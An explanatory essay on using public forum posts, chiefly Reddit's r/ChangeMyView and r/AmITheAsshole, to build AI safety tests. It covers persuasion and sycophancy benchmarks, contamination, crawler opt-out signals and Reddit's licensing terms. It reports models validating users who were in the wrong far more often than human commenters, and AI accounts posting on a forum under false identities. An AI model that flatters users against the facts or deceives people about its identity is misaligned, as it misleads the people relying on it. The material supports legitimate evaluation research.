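# Using public forum posts to test AI systems for safety: consent, provenance, contamination and secrecy

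## How a forum post becomes a test item

A safety test measures how an AI model behaves in situations where bad behaviour would matter, such as when someone asks it for dangerous instructions or wants to hear that he was right to cut off his brother. Most such models today are large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Testers need realistic situations, preferably with a record of how people responded to them. Public forums such as Reddit supply both. Reddit consists of many topic forums called subreddits, where users have for years described their opinions and quarrels in detail and received answers from strangers.

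A *test set* is a fixed collection of items used to measure a model's behaviour without changing the model. Each *test item* is one post as the model receives it, plus whatever the tester needs to grade the answer. The *source post* is the post as its writer published it. A test item can differ a good deal from its source post because testers trim posts, add instructions and sometimes rewrite the whole story.

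### A persuasion test from r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with about 4 million members, users post an opinion with their reasons for holding it, and others try to change their minds. The original poster awards a "delta" to a reply that succeeds. OpenAI built a persuasion test from this material and described the procedure in the o3-mini system card, the safety report released with that model (OpenAI, 2025).

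OpenAI collected existing posts, along with persuasive human replies as a baseline, then prompted its models to write their own replies. Human raters saw a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and used a rubric to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 ratings and turned them into a percentile, which it defined as the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply.

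Scores rose quickly, from the 38th percentile for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT of 2022, to the 77th for o1-mini, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* (2025). OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. It saw no sign of clearly superhuman persuasion, which it set at well above the 95th percentile. These results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

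The percentile is easy to misread because it shows how often the model's replies outscore human ones, but not by how much. Suppose raters give human replies a 2, a 3 or a 4 equally often, and model replies a 3, a 4 or a 5. The model then scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings, which puts it at the 67th percentile, or at the 78th if each of the two ties counts as half a win. (OpenAI did not explain how it treated ties.) The Ars Technica article made the same point, noting that a reply rated 2 beats one rated 1 even though neither is very persuasive. It also noted that the test does not measure how often readers changed their minds. The raters were judging arguments against someone else's opinion.

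OpenAI's description also leaves unclear what kind of human replies formed the baseline. It mentions "persuasive" human replies in one step and a randomly selected human reply in another, while Ars Technica took the comparison to be with a random reply from everyday users. The 85th percentile is a remarkable score if the human replies were mostly delta winners, but much less so if they were ordinary comments, many of them written quickly.

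The test nevertheless informed decisions about release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking severe risks, persuasion was one of four risk categories, and the company could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below once safety measures were in place. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion based on four tests, including the r/ChangeMyView test. In April 2025, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) applied a second version of the framework, which dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore no longer had a formal reason to run the test, but whether it still does is uncertain.

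Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's persuasion test. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had no plans to release the test, and that the test was unrelated to its licensing deal with Reddit (*OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion*, 2025). This makes it a *private test set*, which means that its items are unavailable to the public and to model developers, except in this case OpenAI.

In April 2025, r/ChangeMyView was in uproar over researchers whose AI accounts had posted there under false identities, including that of a sexual assault survivor. A moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) compared OpenAI favourably with them, because it had worked from a downloaded copy of the forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". OpenAI's method did spare forum members from unknowingly arguing with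 a machine, but that doesn't show that the people whose posts were copied had agreed to their use.

### A sycophancy test from r/AmITheAsshole

The second case is public at every stage. On r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers answer with verdicts, chiefly "You're the Asshole" (YTA) or "Not the Asshole" (NTA), and vote on one another's comments. This format is useful for studying *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user to excess. Sycophancy about facts is fairly simple to test, because the tester knows the right answer. A quarrel about a wedding has no answer key, so a tester can use the forum's verdict instead. A *community label* is a forum verdict or vote that a tester uses as the standard for grading a model.

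*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, which it defined as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want to keep up in company. One part of the test consists of 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, each with its top-voted comment. Each model answered each post. GPT-4o then marked the models' answers and the top human comments yes or no on whether they validated the user's feelings, whether they hedged where they could have given plain guidance, and whether they accepted the user's framing of the story.

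A model's score on one behaviour is the average difference between the two sets of marks:

S = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)

Here N is the number of posts, mᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to post i shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the same mark for the human comment. A score of zero means the model shows the behaviour as often as the people on the forum. Across models and behaviours, the average rate was 46 percentage points above the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, validated the poster in 83% of its answers, compared with 7% of the human comments. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the exception, validated the poster about as rarely as people did and accepted the poster's framing less often.

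Some of that gap may reflect politeness rather than sycophancy. The grader's instructions count phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear this" as validation, so an answer that opens kindly and then tells the user to apologise can still be marked as validating. The human responses in the comparison come from a forum where bluntness earns votes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the verdicts reflect the viewpoints of Reddit and, more broadly, Western and American norms, and that the right amount of affirmation depends on context.

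Their second measure avoids most of this. They took 2,000 posts that forum users had judged "Not the Asshole" and used GPT-4o to keep those with a clear wrongdoer on the other side. GPT-4o then retold each story from the wrongdoer's point of view, which left 1,591 pairs. A model had to answer each version with only YTA or NTA. A model that applies any consistent moral standard, even one that forum users would reject, should not answer NTA to both versions. On average, the models did so in 48% of pairs.

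Individual models differ widely from the averages, partly because of how unusable verdicts are counted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 15%, against 68% for Llama-3-8B. But Claude failed to give a usable verdict on at least one half of the pair in 51% of cases, and those pairs count as not sycophantic. Among the pairs Claude did answer, the rate was about 31%. Gemini almost always answered, so missing verdicts had little effect on its score.

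Rewriting the posts is the less reliable step. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, audited the retold posts and found that 52% had lost important details. If the retelling omits the detail that put someone in the wrong, "not the asshole" may be a fair answer to both versions. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

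An earlier version of *ELEPHANT* used a balanced set of r/AmITheAsshole posts and reported that, in 42% of cases, models endorsed behaviour the forum had condemned. The published version replaced both the set and the figure, so any citation of the 42% refers to the earlier set.

Other researchers have since used the published collection. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the YTA posts and 1,000 of the pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, through both the programming interfaces that developers use and the ordinary chat websites. The websites generally produced more sycophancy, but DeepSeek's rate on the pairs was 43% on the website and 82.3% through the programming interface. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used all four collections in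 *ELEPHANT*, which also include general advice questions and single sentences from the subreddit r/Advice. They wanted to find out at which stage of training sycophancy appears, so they needed the same items at every stage.

### One post on two paths

In an invented post on r/AmITheAsshole, a man writes that he sold his sister's piano without asking her, six years after she left it in his garage when she divorced. He mentions the town, the price and what she said on the phone. The top commenter answers "YTA" ("you're the asshole") and says he only needed to send her one text message.

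Yang and colleagues describe the usual sequence for training a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge and miscellaneous collection. It then learns from curated pairs of instructions and answers, and after that from examples in which people preferred one answer to another. If a developer collected the piano post for training, it would normally enter at pre-training, as one of billions of texts. The program tries to predict each next word or part of a word, measures its error, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error slightly. In symbols, the parameters θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error on the text, ∇L gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Models sometimes memorise passages, but the post usually leaves only a minute change, spread over many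 parameters and mixed with the effects of all the other texts.

Testing does not change the model's parameters, θ. The tester gives the post an identifying number and keeps all or most of its wording, then sends it to a model, perhaps with an instruction to answer only YTA or NTA, and stores the answer with the post. A grading program reads the two together, and human annotators check the grader on a sample. If the paper needs an illustration, it may print the passage about the piano word for word, as *ELEPHANT* does with posts in several tables. If the testers publish their data, as Cheng and colleagues did, anyone can download the details of the sister's divorce. The remark about the text message, which a stranger typed in a few seconds, becomes the human standard that the model has to match.

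| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| The post | One of billions of texts; the finished model can run without it | A separate, readable item for as long as the test exists |
| The model's parameters | Change | Stay the same |
| Who reads the post | Usually nobody | Graders and researchers, and anyone at all if the testers publish it |
| The commenters' verdict | More text to learn from | The standard for grading the answer |
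| Weight of a single post | Usually too small to trace | 0.05% of the score in a set of 2,000 |

The same set of posts can also supply both training and test data. To find out whether further training could cure the behaviour, Cheng and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B on roughly 1,500 of the 2,000 YTA posts and kept the rest for the test. Splitting data this way is ordinary practice, but it shows that a post is test data only while someone is using it as such. Nothing in the text itself prevents the next person who downloads it from training on it.

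### Consent, contamination and repeatability

The man with the piano asked for judgement, but only from the readers of one forum, in a thread that would drop out of sight within days. A test set keeps his story in view long after that. The sister did not ask for anything. Cheng and colleagues obtained explicit consent for the one source in their collection that was not public, from the researchers who had compiled it, and described everything else as publicly available. The question of consent is whether public availability is enough, and whether it comes closer to being enough for testing than for training. A test uses far fewer people's words than training does, but it exposes each person more.

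*Contamination* is a model's exposure in training to test items, their labels or close copies, which can distort its score. Forum posts carry this risk from the start because Reddit is a common component of training collections, as Cheng and colleagues noted. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its *training cutoff*, but a post older than the cutoff may already be in the data. At least one post in *ELEPHANT* is about travel in the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, years before any of the 11 models came out.

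Depending on the test, memorized posts can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that has learned the piano thread and its top comment may answer "YTA" from memory and look less sycophantic than it is with a fresh story from a real user. In the persuasion test, a model that has learned the winning replies may look more persuasive than it is. The first error is worse for safety because it hides a fault, while the second only raises a false alarm.

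Testing exposes the posts further. Klem and Peters sent each of their 1,000 YTA posts to the four companies' models 19 times in total, counting repeats and different settings. Each of the 19 answers then went to the GPT-4o grader three times, once for each behaviour, with the post attached as part of the *ELEPHANT* grading instructions. One study therefore transmitted each person's story 76 times. The more people use a test set, the harder it becomes to keep out of training, although this study does not show that any company trained on what it received.

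Repeatability, by contrast, requires test items to stay available and unchanged, so that somebody else can give them to the same model and get roughly the same score. Yang and colleagues could compare stages of training on *ELEPHANT* because the posts were there to download. The combined scores of three open models rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after training on instructions and answers, then changed by less than three points between that stage and the finished model. No outsider can make this kind of comparison with OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView set. But even a public post may not stay available. If the man with the piano deletes his post next week, the testers must either keep a text that its writer has withdrawn or drop the item and accept that later scores rest on a slightly different test. Using posts for training hardly raises this problem, since almost nobody retrains a large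 model to check a result.

To handle any of this, a tester needs to know each item's *provenance*, which is the record of where it came from, how and when the tester obtained it, with what permission, and how anyone changed it afterwards. That record may be short for a YTA post, but for a retold post in *ELEPHANT* it has to include the original post, the forum's verdict on it, and the instruction GPT-4o was given to rewrite it. Without the original, nobody could have noticed that half of the retellings had lost something important.

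## Reading a site's crawler rules and AI opt-outs

Most sites publish a text file, robots.txt, listing the pages that automated visitors may fetch, including any forum posts a tester wants to collect for a test set. AI companies and standards writers are now trying to extend that file to cover how a page is used after it is fetched. An *opt-out signal* is a machine-readable statement by a site that it does not want its content used in a certain way. Most work on these signals has focused on training. None of the main signals has a separate category for testing, so a tester has to work out which existing definition, if any, covers giving a forum post to a model and measuring its answer.

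### What robots.txt controls

Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. Under the protocol, a crawler, which is a program that fetches web pages automatically, requests robots.txt before it fetches anything else from a site. The file consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers on "User-Agent" lines, followed by "Allow" and "Disallow" lines. A crawler follows the group under its own name or, if there isn't one, the group marked with an asterisk. If the file has neither, no rules apply.

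The crawler then compares each address it wants to fetch with the paths in its group and follows the rule with the longest matching path. If a forum disallows `/r/` but allows `/r/advice/`, a crawler may fetch threads under `/r/advice/`, the longer match, but nothing else under `/r/`. If the site has no robots.txt, the crawler may fetch anything. If a server error keeps the crawler from getting the file, it must not fetch anything from the site.

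These rules cover only fetching, so a researcher whose crawler obeys them can still put the pages into a test set, a training collection or a book without breaking any of them. They also apply only to the person who does the fetching. Klem and Peters worked from the published *ELEPHANT* collection, so they didn't need to request the posts from Reddit or read its robots.txt. Reddit changed that file in mid-2024 to block crawlers in general, but copies of older posts still circulate without it.

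A site's crawler rules reflect the wishes of whoever runs the site. Neither the people who post on a forum nor the people they write about can edit its robots.txt file. The operator's reasons may have little to do with either group. A forum that sells access to its posts benefits from blocking crawlers, while one that depends on search traffic benefits from allowing them. The rules are therefore poor evidence of whether posters consent or object to the use of their posts.

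*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) proposes an HTTP header that a server could send with an individual page to state preferences about AI use. In principle, a forum could use it to let each poster set a preference. But a thread contains many people's words, so the person who started it would be deciding for everyone who replied.

The protocol has no means of enforcement, so compliance is voluntary. Koster and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". A site that needs to keep visitors out has to use passwords or block them at the server. However, EU copyright law gives some machine-readable refusals legal force.

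### Testing under the AI Preferences vocabulary

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is trying to give sites a standard way to state which uses they accept. The group's list of uses, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (draft 08, September 2026), edited by Keller and Thomson, has three categories: AI Training, AI Use and Search. A site can allow or disallow each, and if it does neither, its preference counts as "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on how to treat an unknown preference. Search covers applications that direct people to a page's location, so it has little bearing on tests.

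AI Training means using an asset, such as a page or file, to "modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". Testing a model does not change its parameters, so it falls outside this category.

The boundary is less clear inside a company that both tests and trains. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a post, a grader scores the answer, and a program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answering and scoring look just like a test, but the adjustment makes the process AI Training. If a developer instead runs an ordinary test, dislikes the scores and decides to use different training data, the posts affect the parameters only through that decision. The definition probably doesn't cover this, though a forum's operators might feel that it should if they had refused training.

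AI Use is harder to apply. It covers giving an asset to a generative model as input "where the asset is not directly provided by the user", but Keller and Thomson do not define "user". If the tester is the user, the test falls outside the category, because she provides the piano post directly when she sends it to the model from a file. But "user" may instead mean a member of the public who wants something from the model, such as a man who pastes in his own quarrel and asks for advice. A script that feeds 2,000 strangers' posts to a model has no such user, so the test would fall inside the category. The wording supports either reading, though the category seems to be aimed at products that fetch web pages to answer questions, which favours treating the tester as the user.

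The meaning of "directly" is also in dispute. The draft has an open issue on whether someone who supplies only a web address has directly provided the page behind it. The answer would matter for a test in which the model receives a link and fetches the forum thread itself. A discussion on the IETF group's mailing list (2026) about what counts as "directly provided by the user" drew seven messages in three days around the start of September.

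Tests of pure classifiers appear to fall outside both AI Training and AI Use. Keller and Thomson's definition of a generative model excludes any model used for "classification, ranking, or scoring", even if it also explains its output. A tester could therefore give forum posts to a moderation filter that only labels each one as harassment or not. The developer could also train the filter on the posts, because the AI Training category excludes models that perform only non-generative tasks.

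Under these definitions, a single study can fall into several categories. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on forum posts, that was AI Training. When they gave posts to models and collected advice in ordinary prose, that was AI Use or fell into no category, depending on who the user is. The same doubt applies to GPT-4o's retelling of stories from the wrongdoer's side. GPT-4o's yes-or-no marking of the answers looks like scoring, and a model that may reply only YTA or NTA is arguably classifying. But the definition of a generative model also includes any model that a company makes available for generating content, such as GPT-4o. The present wording suggests that a forum's refusal could depend on whether the tester asked for one word or a paragraph, which would be odd.

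Keller and Thomson warn at the top of the draft that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the group has come close to agreeing on AI training and has provisionally agreed on most of the search definition. The group still disagrees about AI use, inference and grounding (supplying a model with web pages or other sources while it answers). Open Future (2026), which recorded the group's 2025 discussions, called the two sides' positions on inference irreconcilable. The editors kept a broad category, which later became AI Use. A tester would be unwise to rely heavily on its exact wording.

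### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single robots.txt signal against AI training. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal Kelley submitted to the IETF that day, describes the mechanism. Kelley works at Anthropic and says it has already started building support for the signal.

The mechanism puts a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. A site writes a group for a "crawler" called `__usage_ai-training` and adds the usual Allow and Disallow lines. In the draft's example, reproduced in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), a site refuses training on everything except its press kit. Crawlers that don't recognise the name skip the group, as they would any group addressed to another crawler. This is more practical than inventing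 a new kind of line, because Google's software discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

According to Kessler's *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (2026), the draft borrows its definition of training from the AI Preferences vocabulary. Under that definition, a forum that adds the group refuses the use of its posts to change a model's parameters but takes no position on their use in tests. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training", which may be narrower if OpenAI does not count later fine-tuning as foundational.

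Two features of the draft are likely to surprise forum operators. First, groups marked with an asterisk, which ordinarily cover every crawler without a group of its own, do not apply to the new name. A forum that has shut out all crawlers has therefore expressed no preference about training, and no robots.txt file in existence on the day of the announcement contained one. Second, the new group does not stop fetching. Sasson explains that a crawler that respects it still requests the page, because the site has restricted only what happens afterwards. A company could comply fully with the signal and still fetch the piano thread and put it in a test set.

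Google and Microsoft also plan to interpret the same lines differently. Google will treat a shared refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended, its older control, unless the site has addressed Google-Extended separately. That control covers both training and grounding in the Gemini apps, so a site can't use it to refuse one without refusing the other. Microsoft is introducing a separate preference for grounding. Neither company's interpretation extends the refusal to testing.

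Cooper notes that anyone can submit a draft of this kind, that people submit over 1,000 a year, and that this one has no official status. She thinks it could still become the standard in practice if the largest companies adopt it, which seems right. Microsoft plans to start on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI has promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic has given no date.

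### Other signals and the names of crawlers

Before the October announcement, the working group had its own plan for attaching preferences to pages. In the draft by Illyes and Thomson, Allow and Disallow lines would still control fetching, while a new "Content-Usage" line would state preferences for how content from pages that crawlers may fetch is used. If a site changed its preferences, the ones in force when the crawler fetched a page would continue to apply until it fetched the page again. The draft expired in May 2026. As of August, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026) listed no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations.

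Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, has a rival scheme called Content Signals. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) defines three labels: `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`. The training label covers training or fine-tuning any AI model, so it would cover the harassment filter that Keller and Thomson leave out. The input label is narrower than AI Use because it concerns grounding and the real-time taking of content for AI search answers. Those uses are very different from giving a model a post that has been in a test set for six months and sending the model's answer to a grader. Testing therefore falls outside Content Signals more clearly than it falls outside the IETF vocabulary.

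Tremante and Romm intended their labels to fall under a broader category, Automated Processing, which was still in the IETF vocabulary in 2025. That category would surely have covered testing, but draft 08 no longer includes it.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format that Reddit and several publishers backed at its launch in 2025, lets a site's robots.txt point to a licence file in which the site can permit or prohibit uses and ask for payment. RSL's labels for training and input resemble Cloudflare's, but it also has a broad label, `ai-all`, for AI uses in general. Of all the current signals, `ai-all` is the most likely to cover a safety test, because running a model on a post is an AI use in any ordinary sense.

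The oldest way for a site to refuse AI companies is to block their crawlers by name. OpenAI has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages in response to a user's request. Anthropic has a similar set of three, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*. Google-Extended differs because no crawler has that name. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, describes it as a label that sites use to tell Google whether pages collected by its ordinary crawlers may be used for Gemini training and grounding. These names cover training, search and answering users, so a site that objects only to testing has no crawler name to block.

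### A sample file

An invented forum, home of the piano thread, might publish this:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no

User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The site's crawler rules are more careful than most forums'. They allow most crawlers, block OpenAI's training crawler, and opt out of training through both Cloudflare's scheme and the shared signal.

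| Use of the piano thread | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university's crawler fetches it | Allowed | The crawler has no group of its own, so the asterisk group applies |
| GPTBot fetches it | Refused | GPTBot has its own group |
| A search engine lists it | Allowed | `search=yes` |
| A company trains a chatbot on it | Refused | `ai-train=no` and the shared signal |
| A company trains a harassment filter on it | Refused by Content Signals only | The shared signal covers only generative models |
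| A chatbot draws on it to answer a question | Unaddressed, except at Google | The file has no `ai-input` value, but Google plans to read the shared signal as a refusal of grounding too |
| A tester gives it to a chatbot and grades the answer | Unaddressed | No line covers testing |
| A tester publishes it in a test set | Unaddressed | No line covers republication |

The GPTBot group makes testing harder for OpenAI, which could not use that crawler to collect the thread. OpenAI could still test on a copy from somewhere else, and a university could collect the thread directly for the same purpose. If the operator replaced the file with a single asterisk group that disallowed everything, the new file would refuse all fetching but would not address any later use, including training.

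### How widely sites use opt-outs

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited about 14,000 web domains that feed common training collections and found that restrictions had risen steeply within a year. By 2024, robots.txt files fully blocked crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and from 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. This means that about 40% or more of C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling but whose robots.txt did not fully block it. A tester who checks only robots.txt or only the terms will often misjudge what a site's owner wants.

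The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) lists several places to look for a site's restrictions: terms of service, metadata embedded in files, robots.txt, paywalls, and servers that block particular crawlers. A site may use any of these without the others, and blocking at the server doesn't appear in any file that an auditor could count.

The counts are also an uncertain guide to what operators think. PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt saw total traffic fall by 23%. Some operators who dislike AI companies presumably leave their files open for that reason. On the other hand, Cloudflare said in September 2025 that it managed robots.txt for more than 3.8 million domains and would set them to allow search and refuse training, so many of those refusals reflect Cloudflare's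 default. These figures also all concern crawling or training. Nobody can count the sites that refuse testing, because there is no standard way to refuse it.

### Should testing have its own category?

The omission dates back to at least 2024, when IBM complained in a position paper for a workshop on AI crawling that there was no standard taxonomy of uses for crawled data. IBM's own list included pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval, but not evaluation.

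The best argument for adding a testing category is that it would let a site explicitly permit testing, so careful testers would not have to rely on the absence of a refusal. A forum might refuse to help companies build chatbots but welcome tests of whether those chatbots flatter people who have treated their families badly. At present, it can allow fetching and refuse training, which leaves testing unaddressed, or it can block all crawlers, including testers'.

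Some forums would want to allow training but refuse testing. An operator could reasonably object more to testing, because a public test set exposes each post more than training does. Many operators who write "no AI training" probably think they have refused all use by AI companies, and a separate line for testing would at least show them that those words don't cover it.

A catch-all category would also close that gap, but the working group has already argued over one. Slides from an IETF status update list coverage of unexpected uses as the argument for it and unintended consequences as the argument against. In the mailing-list thread *AI Processing*, a participant signing as Ekr asked how refusing every use of a page differs from telling crawlers not to fetch it. That is a fair objection to a catch-all, but it is weaker against a category for testing alone, which a site could refuse while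 still allowing search.

The main worry about a testing category is that it would restrict research. Safety tests depend on posts about conflict, cruelty and bad advice, and the operators of forums with many such posts may not want the attention. A platform that sells its own chatbot could refuse tests that might embarrass it. Defaults make the problem worse. If a company like Cloudflare set testing to "no" for millions of domains, testers who obeyed could not use posts from any of them, whatever the individual operators thought. The remaining posts would come from sites unusually willing to allow testing, and scores based on them might be weak evidence of how models behave elsewhere.

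Those who obeyed the signal would mostly be university researchers with an ethics board and a paper to publish. A company with a private test set could ignore it, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The same is true of training to some extent, but training collections are large enough that models sometimes reproduce pieces of them, whereas a private test need not leave any trace in the model. Keller and Thomson say they want categories to describe "concrete, observable outcomes", which is a poor fit for a test that nobody outside the company can see.

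An exception for research might answer part of this worry, and the group once had something close to one. IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2025) gave examples of who might justifiably ignore a refusal, including an educational institution whose scholars needed to develop or use research tools, and a site that wanted to detect harmful uploads. Draft 08 no longer has the list. Keller and Thomson now let the recipient decide whether to follow a preference, which gives researchers the same protection as everyone else.

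A standard category for testing would let sites permit it, which looks useful, but also refuse it, which looks risky. Such a category is unlikely to arrive soon. IETF minutes from March 2026 record that the group had made progress by removing many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, so it is probably not looking to add new ones.

In the meantime, a file like the sample above allows a tester to fetch the thread but doesn't settle whether she may use it in a test. She should save a dated copy of the file, because sites change these files and a later version won't show which rules applied when she collected the posts. She should then read the site's terms and any licence that covers the data. Keller and Thomson expect specific agreements to override machine-readable preferences, so a contract may permit a use that the file disallows or forbid one that it doesn't mention.

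## Checking platform terms and licensing deals

Permission to use a forum post usually depends on two agreements. Authors license their posts to the platform when they publish them, and the platform then decides which companies and researchers may use the posts and on what terms. A laboratory can therefore hold a valid licence to a post without the author knowing, and a researcher may break the platform's rules even if the author would welcome the research.

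### What authors grant to Reddit

Suppose the man with the piano posted on Reddit. Under the User Agreement, he keeps ownership of his post but grants Reddit a licence. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) lists the licence's terms as worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable and sublicensable. "Sublicensable" matters most here, because it lets Reddit pass his permission on to a laboratory without asking him. Because the licence is also irrevocable, he can't withdraw his permission if he dislikes the laboratory.

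The licence that the author grants Reddit lets the platform copy, modify and adapt the post, and the agreement gives AI training as one example of a permitted use. These terms are broad enough to cover testing too, including the kind of retelling that Cheng and colleagues did for *ELEPHANT*.

A post's author still has some control over its use. He can delete the post, and Reddit's contracts require its licensees to honour deletions, though copies outside those contracts survive. Because the licence he grants Reddit is non-exclusive, he can also give his text to anyone else, or decline to. A tester who needs only 30 posts could ask each author for a copy, which would avoid most of the problems below. But the author cannot let Reddit license his post to one company but not another, or for tests but not for training.

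The commenter who wrote "YTA" granted Reddit the same licence for his comment, so a test item that includes a community label depends on licences from at least two people. Reddit can pass on only the rights its users gave it. The sister gave it none, and her brother had no power to waive her privacy.

Reddit does not own the copyright in most of what it licenses, a point Masnick makes against the company in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (2026). This lack of ownership helps explain why Reddit controls access to posts mainly through contracts and technical barriers.

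### Reddit's rules for everyone else

According to Reddit's *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand Improperly Removed Action* (2025), a filing in its suit against Anthropic, the User Agreement binds every visitor, including bots. Visitors may not commercially exploit Reddit's content without an agreement, or scrape it without prior written consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that, at a hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that the agreement lets bots crawl the site but not scrape it. Extracting 2,000 threads to build a test set is scraping in any ordinary sense of the word.

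Permission to crawl can also depend on the crawler. SerpApi, a company that sells access to scraped search results, alleges that since July 1, 2024 Reddit has served Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else a file that prohibits it. Rijo recounts that three days after the change, a consultant used one of Google's testing tools to fetch the file as Google's crawler receives it and found that it still permitted indexing. A researcher who opens the file in her browser sees only the public version.

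Under Reddit's Public Content Policy, from May 2024, companies that want Reddit's data must agree not to use it to build a competitor, construct user identities for background checks or train AI that generates spam, and not to archive deleted content, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). Steve Huffman, the chief executive, said commercial users should pay under "bespoke" arrangements resembling mergers and acquisitions. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* notes that Reddit promised never to license private messages or moderators' mail. Reddit also set up a subreddit, r/reddit4researchers, to support research.

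The Responsible Builder Policy also requires people who collect the data to get Reddit's approval before they start. They may not use the data commercially or train models on it unless Reddit has approved that use, and they may not infer sensitive traits, such as health, about the people who posted.

### Whether the rules reach testing

Reddit's ban on unapproved model training probably doesn't cover testing, since a test doesn't change the model's parameters. Reddit could argue that "training" is shorthand for developing a model, as developers often speak of training and test data as two parts of one dataset. But that reading is strained, because the policy could easily have mentioned evaluation. Courts also tend to interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it.

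Reddit's approval rule applies to collecting the data, whatever the tester plans to do with it, so she needs approval even for 2,000 posts that no model will ever train on. She should also describe the test in her application. If she gets approval to study how people apologise and then uses the posts to grade chatbots, she has gone beyond what Reddit approved.

The commercial-use rule is a greater problem for companies. ZDNET quotes Reddit as requiring payment from those who use its data "to power, augment, or enhance your product or service" commercially. A company that tests a model for sycophancy and then fixes it has enhanced its product, even if the test itself earns nothing and delays the release. OpenAI's persuasion test is a slightly harder case, because it helped determine whether OpenAI could release a model but may not have changed the model. Reddit would presumably call both uses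 commercial, and that seems the better reading for a company that sells access to its models.

Testers with no commercial purpose can still break the rule on sensitive traits. Suppose a researcher wants to know how chatbots treat people with depression and has a model search r/AmITheAsshole for posts whose writers seem depressed. Her test set then records an inference about each writer's health. Choosing posts whose writers mention a diagnosis themselves would be safer. The rule probably restricts testing more than training, because a tester keeps each post as a separate item with her own labels attached.

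Testing a commercial chatbot also means sending posts to the company that runs it, as Klem and Peters did. A researcher with approval for non-commercial work should check whether that approval lets her send the posts, and whether the company may train on them. Otherwise she could give the company posts that Reddit had refused to license to it.

### What the licensing deals cover

Reddit announced its deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Reuters reported that Google would pay about $60 million a year. In its IPO filing, Reddit valued the data licences it signed in January 2024 at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Neither Reddit nor OpenAI published the price of their deal.

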